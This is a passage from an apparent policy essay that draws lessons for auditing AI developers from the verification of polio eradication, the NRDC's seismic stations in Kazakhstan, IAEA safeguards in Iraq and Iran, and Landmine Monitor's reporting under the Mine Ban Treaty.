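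Volunteers look for cases of paralysis where health services are limited. Afghanistan had about 50,000 of these volunteers in 2024, according to the Afghan edition of *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. The CORE Group Partners Project, a consortium of about 34 international and local organisations, gives volunteers smartphones in places that government health workers often can't reach. The Independent Monitoring Board credits this system with 43% of recent paralysis reports from the project's areas.

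The system also tests whether people are searching for cases properly. Other diseases paralyse some children every year even where there is no polio, so if a large region reports no paralysed children, the most likely explanation is that nobody is looking. WHO's minimum is one reported case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15. It rises to two in countries at risk and to three where polio is endemic or there is an outbreak.

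Health workers then collect two stool samples from each child, at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, and send them to a WHO-accredited laboratory. At least 80% of cases should have adequate samples. The laboratory distinguishes wild virus from vaccine virus, and genetic sequencing can show where a strain came from.

If the samples are late or spoiled, a clinician examines the child again after 60 days, and a national committee of volunteer specialists reviews the file. If weakness remains and the committee can't rule out polio, it classifies the case as "polio-compatible", which WHO treats as a sign that surveillance failed.

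The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord on AI contain no equivalent of the non-polio rate. If an auditor reports that a developer's controls are working, outsiders have no standard way to tell whether the audit was careful or superficial.

### A worked example

At the basic rate, a country with 16 million children under 15 should find at least 160 cases of non-polio paralysis a year. The minimum rises to 320 if the country is at risk of polio from a neighbour, and to 480 in an outbreak. If the country is at risk and finds 352 cases, or 2.2 per 100,000, it meets the minimum. It also needs adequate stool samples from at least 282 of those 352 children, so samples from 290 would be enough.

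Suppose 2 million of the children live in a northern province at war. Health workers there should find 40 cases but find only 10, a rate of 0.5. In the rest of the country they find 342 cases among 14 million children, a rate of 2.4, which is enough to lift the national rate above the threshold. Polio could spread in the north for years without the national figures showing a problem.

Real figures also show that national results can hide local gaps. Whitmire and colleagues found that 25 of 28 high-risk countries met both national targets in 2024, but 110 of the 499 provinces and similar areas in those countries missed at least one. In Niger, nearly 82% of cases had adequate samples, yet only half of the country's regions reached the 80% target.

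Checking smaller areas helps only up to a point. In a district with 50,000 children, a rate of two per 100,000 means one case a year. If that were the true rate, even surveillance that caught every case would find none in more than a third of years, by chance.

### Sewage and certification

Infected people shed the virus whether or not they fall ill, so laboratories also test sewage. In 2023 they tested 15,886 samples from 1,462 sites in 68 countries, according to the worldwide edition of *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. Sewage normally contains other gut viruses from the same family, so how often laboratories detect them is a check on the sampling and testing. A country meets the target if they are detected in more than half of the samples at more than 80% of its sites. Only 10 of the 28 high-risk countries met the target in 2024.

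A country cannot declare itself free of polio, however good its results. The health ministry assembles the evidence, and a national committee of independent experts reviews it. The government appoints these experts in consultation with WHO, and nobody responsible for running the programme may serve on the committee. The committee sends its findings to a regional commission of international specialists. Only that commission can certify the region as polio-free, and a global commission will certify the world.

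Certification requires at least two years without wild virus from any source, and surveillance good enough to have detected the virus if it were present. Five of WHO's six regions have been certified. The global commission has also certified the eradication of two of the three types of wild virus: type 2 in 2015, sixteen years after it was last detected, and type 3 in 2019.

But good surveillance doesn't stop transmission. The global commission considers surveillance in Pakistan close to certification standard, though the country has never stopped the virus. In Afghanistan, the head of the national polio programme told the Independent Monitoring Board that the government would not permit house-to-house vaccination, and no partner can force it to.

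### The Independent Monitoring Board

The board has assessed the partnership's progress since 2010. Its chair is Liam Donaldson, a former chief medical officer of England. The board is independent, but two of its three other members in 2025 had held senior posts in partner agencies, one as director of the CDC and the other as a WHO regional director.

The Independent Monitoring Board questions national officials and the partners at length, then writes its report without showing them a draft. It corrects any factual errors in the online version after publication. Most of its data come from the partnership, but it does its own analysis. This gives the board unusual freedom over what it publishes, since AI developers usually want the right to redact outside reports.

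The board's judgement has held up well. In 2023, when wild polio seemed close to eradication, the board found the goal of stopping its transmission by the end of the year "off track" and vaccine-derived virus "not under control". The programme missed both goals, and wild cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. The board later attributed Pakistan's apparent progress in 2021–23 largely to Covid precautions, according to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*.

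Some of the board's findings have changed policy. In 2011 the board urged the World Health Assembly to declare the persistence of polio a global health emergency, and in May 2012 the Assembly declared a "programmatic emergency". In November 2012 the board asked for compulsory vaccination of travellers leaving countries where polio was endemic. WHO recommended this for Pakistan and two other countries in May 2014, but by then the virus had also spread to Syria, so the change can't be credited to the board alone.

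The partnership can also acknowledge the board's advice without acting on it. GPEI publicly welcomed the 2025 report and agreed that lower funding would create problems. But Presern and Phillips found no single place showing which of the board's recommendations the partnership had accepted and carried out. They proposed that it publish a formal response to each report, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation. This would require very few resources, and an AI developer could publish the same kind of response to an outside assessment of its models.

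### Nigeria, 2016

WHO took Nigeria off the list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, after more than a year without a case of wild polio. In August 2016, wild poliovirus was found in paralysed children in Borno, a north-eastern state where the armed group Boko Haram controlled large areas. Its closest known relative dated from 2011, so the virus had probably been circulating undetected for about five years.

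The national surveillance figures had looked good, but the virus survived where health workers couldn't go, as in the imaginary northern province, and no national average could have revealed it. The programme responded by using satellite images to estimate how many people lived in the inaccessible settlements and recruiting informants who could move in and out of them. The African region did not receive its certificate until August 2020. The certification rules worked in this case, because losing endemic status did not certify Nigeria as free of polio.

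### The 2016 vaccine switch

The other failure that year was the partnership's own decision to remove type 2 from the oral vaccine. Once the global commission had certified that wild type 2 virus was gone, the type 2 part of the vaccine could only do harm, because it still caused occasional paralysis and vaccine-derived outbreaks. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine containing only types 1 and 3. Children were also supposed to get at least one injection covering all three types.

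The injected vaccine protects a child from paralysis, but a child who has never had the oral vaccine can still carry and spread the virus. The injected vaccine was also in short supply, and type 2 outbreaks had not ended everywhere before the switch. Responses to later outbreaks were often slow, and they relied on a type 2 oral vaccine that could start new ones. A more stable vaccine began to replace it in 2021.

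In 2024 independent experts commissioned by the partnership released a draft evaluation that called the switch an "unqualified failure". They counted more than 3,300 children paralysed by type 2 vaccine-derived virus after it. Although surveillance had detected these outbreaks as they happened, the partnership took eight years to get a formal evaluation of its own policy. The partners had planned and carried out the switch together, so few people inside the programme had an interest in calling it a mistake.

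### Vaccination as cover for spying

In July 2011 *The Guardian* revealed that the CIA had used a vaccination drive to look for Osama bin Laden. A Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, had offered hepatitis B vaccine in Abbottabad to try to get DNA from bin Laden's family. The drive was not for polio, but polio vaccinators also go from door to door, and militants had long accused them of spying.

In June 2012 militant commanders banned polio vaccination in North and South Waziristan, and that December gunmen killed nine polio workers within a few days. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared districts and age groups before and after the disclosure and found that childhood vaccination fell by 12 to 20% for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. Pakistan had 306 polio cases in 2014, its most in over a decade. The CIA is not solely to blame, since the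 commanders also cited American drone strikes and cases had fallen in 2012.

In August 2013, after vaccination workers had already died, the CIA's director ordered the agency to stop making operational use of vaccination programmes. The White House disclosed the order in May 2014. GPEI had no part in the Abbottabad operation, but one of its partners, the CDC, belonged to the same government as the CIA. An international partnership to check AI would need a similar rule from the start, because developers and governments that suspected one inspector of spying would have good reason to shut out all of them.

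### Smallpox

States played a larger part in the eradication of smallpox. National health services vaccinated people and searched for cases, and WHO coordinated them under an intensified programme from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Once a country had gone at least two years without a case, international commissions appointed by WHO examined its records and checked them in the field, looking for recent scars and asking people whether they had seen the rash. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted its conclusion in May 1980.

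Smallpox was easier to detect than polio. It nearly always produced a visible rash and left many survivors with scars for life, so a visiting commission could find traces of an outbreak that officials had missed or hidden. Most polio infections leave no outward trace. The comparison therefore does not show that states verify eradication better than partnerships do. But both programmes left the final decision to people who had not run the campaign, and gave them evidence about how hard each country had looked for cases.

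## Nuclear arms control: a scientists' test-site experiment and state inspection

Governments usually verify nuclear arms agreements themselves, with inspectors, satellites and spies. But in 1986 an American campaign group set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the US government was still arguing that nobody could verify a ban on testing. The campaigners worked by invitation, whereas the international inspectors who check civilian nuclear plants have legal rights of entry. Even so, Iraq and Iran both hid large projects from those inspectors for years.

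### The dispute over small tests

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests everywhere except underground, because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban there. President Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. The physicist Frank von Hippel recounts this in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), an interview about his part in the 1986 test-site experiment.

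Seismologists can monitor a ban because an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. They have to detect the tremor and then identify its cause. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, treated detection as the easier task. Instruments in Norway had clearly recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away. (One kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 13 kilotons.)

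Identifying the cause of a tremor is harder. Seismologists could dismiss over 90% of Soviet tremors as too deep for a test or in an implausible place. For the rest, they compared the seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards about equally in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces more sideways motion. But these differences are less clear in small events, and a large quarry blast looks much like a small nuclear test.

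A state could also try to hide a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern, which would muffle the seismic signal. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this could make the signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies, but only seven to ten times weaker at high ones. Instruments that recorded high frequencies might therefore detect a muffled test, though for small explosions the instruments would probably have to be inside the Soviet Union.

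The two governments also disagreed about large tests. In 1974 they had agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that the American estimates were too high. The US formula for estimating a test's size from its seismic waves came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. When officials applied it to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. The rock under Kazakhstan also carries waves well, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were, and government analysts corrected for only about half of the difference.

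### Three stations in Kazakhstan

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended testing on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed to von Hippel that a credible third party could check for such tests.

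Von Hippel found three candidates to monitor the moratorium. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, felt unable to do so because the United States had not joined it. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group whose physicist Thomas Cochran knew little about seismology but had been developing a similar plan.

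On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to run three stations around the main test site in each country. Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and recruited university seismologists to do the work. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

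Both governments still had to allow the project. The NRDC got an American export licence for the equipment in little more than a week. Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo had opposed the project, and that when Gorbachev suggested dropping it, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project in a resolution, CPSU CC (1986), dated 9 July, the day the first station opened. The committee also ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report, so the Soviet leadership clearly saw the publicity value.

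The stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, up to about 200 km from the test site. The team began with portable seismometers on the surface. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the permanent design, with high-frequency instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. Soviet staff would run the stations continuously, and visiting Americans would work from Karkaralinsk.

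### What the monitors could not record

In July 1986, with 20 tons of equipment already in Moscow, Soviet officials told the Americans that they did not have permission to go to the test site. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran says that, as a compromise, he and Velikhov signed a memorandum stating that the research did not require recording nuclear tests.

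The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. A few days before each test, a military official flew to each station, and the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. The NRDC had asked Gorbachev for permission to keep recording but was refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. It took time to get the team back to restart the equipment, and by April the stations had been off for about half the time since testing resumed.

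Cochran argued that this did not defeat the experiment's purpose of showing that outsiders could detect secret tests. He was partly right, because nobody needs a seismometer to detect a test the host has announced. But a permanent monitor that the host could switch off would be a poor check on a ban, even though each shutdown would warn everyone that a test might be coming. An AI developer that gave evaluators access except during its most sensitive training runs would leave a similar gap.

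The American government was obstructive too. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations unless they first watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method of measuring an explosion with a cable buried beside it. The Soviet government rejected this condition, so in November 1986 its scientists had to stay in California and choose the Nevada sites using slides, rock samples and maps.

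### The calibration explosions

In September 1987 the Soviet side set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. These sizes were chosen because, if a cavern reduces the seismic signal of a one-kiloton explosion by a factor of 70, it should look like an ordinary explosion of about 14 tons.

All three stations picked up strong signals, including the high frequencies. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived just before one of the explosions, and the seismologists could easily tell the two events apart. The project's chief seismic adviser, Charles Archambeau, concluded that instruments well over 1,000 km away could detect a muffled one-kiloton test, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987).

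The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious, reporting that experts still disagreed about how well results from near one test site would apply across the Soviet Union. It also found no convincing evidence that seismologists could confidently identify muffled tests below one or two kilotons, even if they detected them. It considered monitoring reliable above 10 kilotons. The explosions therefore strengthened the case for a very low limit on the size of tests, but they did not prove that monitoring would catch every violation of a complete ban.

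The NRDC said from the start that it wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban, which is a reason to treat its conclusions with care. But the seismologists' recordings were also open to people who disagreed with the NRDC. A new agreement in June 1987 also allowed the team to record Soviet nuclear tests from five stations more than 1,000 km from the test site.

### What the project changed

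In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for nearly all US nuclear tests above one kiloton. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure and later joined the NRDC, said that even supporters of a ban had given it no chance. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. Congress did not force a halt to testing until October 1992, and international negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

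Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who all took part in these events, link the stations to the treaty in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. The sequence they describe has a six-year gap, during which the Cold War ended and a Kazakh protest movement, which began after two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, helped to close the test site. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues from Russian archives and interviews that international activists were at times crucial to Soviet policy, though many observers think their influence was negligible.

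The claim that the experiment changed the argument about verification is easier to defend. After July 1986, nobody could claim that the Soviet Union would never allow foreign instruments near its test site. The US Air Force later took over funding for the stations. The 1996 treaty is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network is running and detected North Korea's first test, of less than a kiloton, in 2006.

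### A warhead on the Black Sea

The next joint experiment concerned cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet government wanted to limit these missiles, but American negotiators objected that inspectors could not tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intrusive searches. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, scientists from both countries tested radiation detectors on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which was carrying one nuclear-armed cruise missile. The US government opposed the experiment, according to Cochran (1989).

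The American team put a germanium detector on the launch tube and detected gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials used in warheads. The team estimated that it could probably have identified them from four metres away. A Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead at about 70 metres. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the helicopter's equipment as a working system of the Soviet Navy, so the Soviet government already had this tool before outsiders saw it demonstrated.

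Conditions favoured detection because the scientists knew where the missile was, and its launcher was unshielded and above deck. Finding a hidden warhead, or showing that a ship had none, would have been much harder. Cochran later told the CNDSI Oral History Project that he had known detectors could not verify the removal of warheads from ships, and had used the question as an opportunity to run experiments. The result supported close-range inspection more than monitoring from a distance.

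### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for state-led inspection. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept the agency's checks on its nuclear material, called safeguards. The agency has no general mandate to police weapons tests, so no international inspector had a right to go where the NRDC was working.

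The state first declares its nuclear plants and material. Each plant keeps accounts of what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with the state's reports, then count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, in time for governments to respond. It checks more often where a state could quickly turn the material into a weapon.

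| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium starts the year with 500 kg, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but inspectors measure 594 kg. The missing 6 kg could be measurement error, since a typical error of 1% on 2,000 kg is 20 kg. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5%, inspectors should react only to gaps of about 33 kg or more. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 66 kg, enough for eight bombs.

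If the plant closes its accounts every month, about 167 kg passes through in each period and the typical error falls to 1.7 kg. Inspectors could then detect a loss of about 5.5 kg with the same confidence, ignoring errors in measuring the remaining stock. Large plants therefore need frequent accounts as well as cameras and seals.

The 8 kg figure is disputed. In a 1995 paper for the NRDC, Cochran and Paine argued that skilled designers could use much less plutonium and that the IAEA should cut its figure to about 1 kg, which it has not done. Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" would first have to decide what to measure, since dangerous AI capabilities, unlike plutonium, can't be measured by weight.

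### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounting for declared material does little to reveal a programme that a state leaves out of its declaration entirely. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites. The agency could in theory demand a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had never done so.

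After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors into its nuclear sites, declared or not. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month. It later admitted that after invading Kuwait it had also planned to make a bomb with highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel.

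In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement between each state and the agency. Under it, a state must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and related research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for dust that may reveal past enrichment. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state can legally refuse it.

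### Natanz

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, said at a Washington press conference that Iran was building a plant at Natanz to make nuclear fuel. The site was an undeclared enrichment plant, but the group did not identify it as one. The group was not a neutral source, because it wanted to overthrow the Iranian government. The United States also listed its main member organisation as a terrorist organisation.

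In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research institute in Washington, published commercial satellite images of Natanz. Its analysts concluded from the large underground halls that the plant was probably for enriching uranium with centrifuges. The IAEA had been asking Iran about the site since September. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003 and found about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant.

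The exiles and the institute therefore helped make the site public, though they may not have discovered it. American intelligence agencies apparently already knew about Natanz, and some accounts trace the exiles' information to a foreign government. But governments can keep intelligence secret for years. Once the location and photographs were public, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency had to address the question openly.

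Neither group could establish whether Iran had broken its agreement. The rules Iran then followed required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not necessarily a violation. The IAEA examined records, interviewed officials and took samples, and found that Iran had breached its agreement by importing and processing uranium without reporting it. In September 2005 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

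### Who could go first, and who could compel

The NRDC could go first because it represented no government and committed only itself. If the Reagan administration had joined the project, it would have conceded that a test ban might be verifiable, which it was resisting. The NRDC told Washington early on that it would gladly hand the project over, which made the experiment easy for officials to tolerate and later adopt.

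Non-state scientists also had more reason to publish. The stations produced the first unclassified data on how strongly seismic waves weaken between the two test areas. By contrast, van der Vink and Paine report that the US government refused to release the yields of past Soviet tests even after Moscow gave permission. The IAEA also keeps most of what its inspectors learn confidential, because states would otherwise tell it less.

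Only states could overcome a refusal of access, and they rarely did. The NRDC had to switch off its instruments when the Soviet military told it to. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea and was refused. It reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. Inspectors got nearly unlimited access in Iraq only because Iraq had just lost a war.

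Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can also veto action against itself or an ally. This is a serious weakness for AI, because the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, both have a veto.

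## The landmine treaty: campaigners who report on governments

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or comes near it, sometimes decades after soldiers laid it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. Governments report on themselves, and the treaty has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. The campaigners who pressed for the ban compare the governments' reports with whatever public evidence they can find.

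### How campaigners got the treaty

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They included Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group, which clears mines, and Handicap International, which helps people injured by them. According to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the founders had seen in their own work how mines maimed people and held back development.

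In May 1996, governments revised an older agreement that restricted landmines, but again did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Willing governments negotiated it among themselves rather than in the UN's disarmament conference, where a single country can block a decision. Egypt and Iran still object that the ban was negotiated outside the UN.

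At the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States first asked for an exception for Korea, then for a nine-year delay that would have let it keep mines there. It left when the others refused. Axworthy said that the states that favoured a ban were not prepared to "pay any price" for American participation, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa that December.

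Governments recognised the campaign's efforts by name in the treaty's preamble, which appears in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. The credit therefore does not come only from campaigners, who would naturally describe the treaty as their achievement. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, also won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. However, the campaign had needed Canada to start the negotiations and Austria to draft the text.

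### Why there are no inspectors

Germany hosted a meeting in Bonn in April 1997 on how to verify the treaty, according to a history on the legal site lagen.nu. Some governments wanted detailed verification. Others saw the treaty as humanitarian law and thought a clear rule against mines mattered more than a system for catching cheats. The final text is closer to the second view. Mines are also much harder for inspectors to account for than plutonium, since an army may own millions of them and many are small enough to hold in one hand.

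Under Article 7, each government must report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then by 30 April every year. It must list the number and type of mines it has in stock, has destroyed and is keeping for training, and, as far as possible, the location of mined areas.

Article 8 sets out what happens if one member suspects another of a breach:

1. The government with the suspicion sends questions through the Secretary-General, and the other government has 28 days to answer.
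2. If the answer is missing or unsatisfactory, the matter can go to the next meeting of member states, or to a special meeting if a third of them want one.
3. A majority at the meeting can send up to nine experts to investigate. They must give at least 72 hours' notice and can normally stay for 14 days.
4. After reading the experts' report, the meeting can ask the government to put things right by a set date.

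The host would have to let the experts into any place under its control where they could expect to find relevant facts, although it could shield sensitive equipment and reject individual experts in advance. But the treaty sets no penalties. Only governments can start the procedure, though campaigners may attend the meetings as observers.

### How Landmine Monitor works

The campaign set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998, before the treaty came into force, and has published a report every year since 1999. The preface to the 2025 edition describes the project as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". Its researchers mostly use public information and stay out of war zones.

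Each country profile covers the same subjects, including mine use, production, stocks, clearance, casualties and help for victims. More than a dozen researchers contributed work on over 30 countries to the 2025 edition, and a central team of editors updated the profiles. They compare a government's Article 7 report with its statements at UN meetings, press coverage, soldiers' posts on social media and other organisations' investigations. They also interview officials and invite governments to send corrections.

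The editors do most of their research between January and October, and the report appears shortly before the treaty's annual meeting. Five NGOs review it together with senior editors and campaign staff. Some reviewers also work on the report. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch, for example, worked on the 2025 chapter about compliance with the ban and sat on the review committee. This makes the review less independent than an outside one would be, though readers can check most of the evidence in the footnotes.

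The campaigners' report covers every country under the same headings, so it includes governments that comply. This avoids one weakness of IBFAN's collection, which records only formula violations. Campaigners can also compare each year's figures in the Article 7 reports with the previous year's. The Paris Call's standard format for AI evaluation results could allow the same comparison if developers had to use it every year.

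### Money from governments

The 2025 edition received money from private donors, the Holy See and the governments of Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. The American money could support only research on subjects such as casualties, clearance and help for victims, so it did not pay for the chapter on which governments use, make or stockpile mines.

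The editors criticised the United States anyway. The 2025 edition reports that the Biden administration sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, contrary to its own policy. The next edition reported that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

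This is good evidence that American funding did not silence the Monitor. It is weaker evidence about the influence of the other donors, all of which belong to the treaty and mostly want it to succeed. Greece and Ukraine, the two members still breaking the treaty's rules on stockpiles, were not among the donors. Donors can also do harm without trying to influence the reporting. Ruth Bottomley, who edits the Monitor's research on funding, told UN News (2025) that heavy dependence on a few donors had left mine clearance and related work vulnerable when the United States froze its funding that year.

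### Mines that should no longer exist

Each government must destroy its stocks within four years of the treaty taking effect for it. By November 2026, 94 countries had done so, destroying more than 55 million mines in total, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Greece missed its deadline in March 2008 and Ukraine in June 2010, and both still have mines.

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records that Greece began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but that the transfers paused in 2025. Ukraine had destroyed more than 3.4 million mines by 2020 and last reported having almost as many left. Both governments had declared their stocks, so nobody needed an inspector to discover that they had missed their deadlines for destroying them. Campaigners have publicised these breaches for well over a decade, but neither country has finished destroying its mines.

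### Ukraine's use of mines

Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. Evidence that Ukraine was also using them began to appear in January 2023, when Human Rights Watch reported that rockets had scattered mines around Izium while Russia occupied the city, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. That March a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Ukrainian forces had probably used such mines there. Ukraine said it was investigating, and said in June 2025 that it still was.

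By then Ukrainian units were posting videos of drones dropping mines, and a commander had described homemade mines to the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Some of the other evidence came from Russian military channels, which had a reason to accuse Ukraine. The Ukrainian posts are more convincing because the soldiers were describing their own conduct. The Monitor's editors could not verify exact locations, and in 2025 they reported only "increasing indications" of use on an unclear scale. In 2026 they stated plainly that Ukraine was using and producing mines in violation of the treaty.

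In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. It argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Ukraine joined. The campaign replied that members had promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and that the treaty allows neither exceptions nor withdrawal during an armed conflict. Several governments sent formal objections to the UN, but Ukraine went on using mines. Ukraine also received 28% of international funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Cutting that money would have hurt civilians more than the army.

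### The Thai-Cambodian border

Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the treaty. On 16 July 2025 a mine injured Thai soldiers on patrol near the border between them, and Thailand accused Cambodian forces of having laid it recently. More soldiers lost limbs in the following weeks. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and that no credible independent investigation had taken place. A UK-based mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most.

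Thailand sent questions under Article 8 on 24 July and more evidence on 22 August, and Cambodia answered in October. The Nation's *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Thai army took a delegation with observers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Malaysia to one of the sites. But the army chose the site and gave the briefing. CEN's *កម្ពុជា បដិសេធការចោទប្រកាន់ដដែលៗរបស់ថៃ* (2026), a Cambodian news report, says that Cambodia again rejected the accusations at the treaty's annual meeting on 3 December 2026.

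The Monitor has not settled the question either. The National reports that its 2026 edition treats mine use on this border as unconfirmed. Human Rights Watch was less careful when it announced the same edition, and listed the border among places where mines were increasingly in use. A fact-finding mission under Article 8 would be much better placed to find out, and Cambodia could invite one at any time without a vote.

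### Armed groups and Geneva Call

Rebel groups also lay mines, but only states can join the treaty. Geneva Call, a Swiss NGO, therefore offers them a Deed of Commitment, in which a group promises to give up antipersonnel mines completely and to cooperate in clearing them. Article 3 commits the group to "allow and cooperate in the monitoring and verification" of its promise. In a news article on ReliefWeb, Geneva Call's Nicolas Florquin said groups may sign because it lets them claim the moral high ground and press their government to do the same. He also acknowledged that some signatories were unresponsive and that fighting or government travel restrictions could keep monitors out.

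The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting the Philippine government on the island of Mindanao, signed in 2000. Geneva Call (2002) reports that its first verification mission, in January 2002, was to this group. New accusations followed when fighting worsened in August 2008. By May 2009 Geneva Call had identified more than 20, mostly from the government, and the Front denied them all.

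Both sides agreed to a second mission, which Belgium paid for. It took place from 17 to 26 November 2009. A Geneva Call employee led the team, which included a Belgian law professor and a technical specialist from the Mines Advisory Group. They visited sites, inspected devices allegedly from those sites, interviewed witnesses and studied documents. Representatives of both sides' ceasefire committees travelled with the team and provided security, which made the visits possible but may have made witnesses more guarded.

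| What the team investigated | Had anyone used antipersonnel mines? | Were the Front's forces responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| One series of incidents | Yes | Substantial grounds to think they may have been involved |
| Another series of incidents | Yes | Not established |
| A single incident | More likely than not | Substantial grounds to think they may have been involved |
| Another single incident | No | Not applicable |

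The team found no evidence that the Front's leaders had known about or condoned any use of mines. Geneva Call gave the report to the Front in December 2009, shared it with the government, and announced the main findings in March 2010. It later launched the full report at the Front's camp, according to GMA News.

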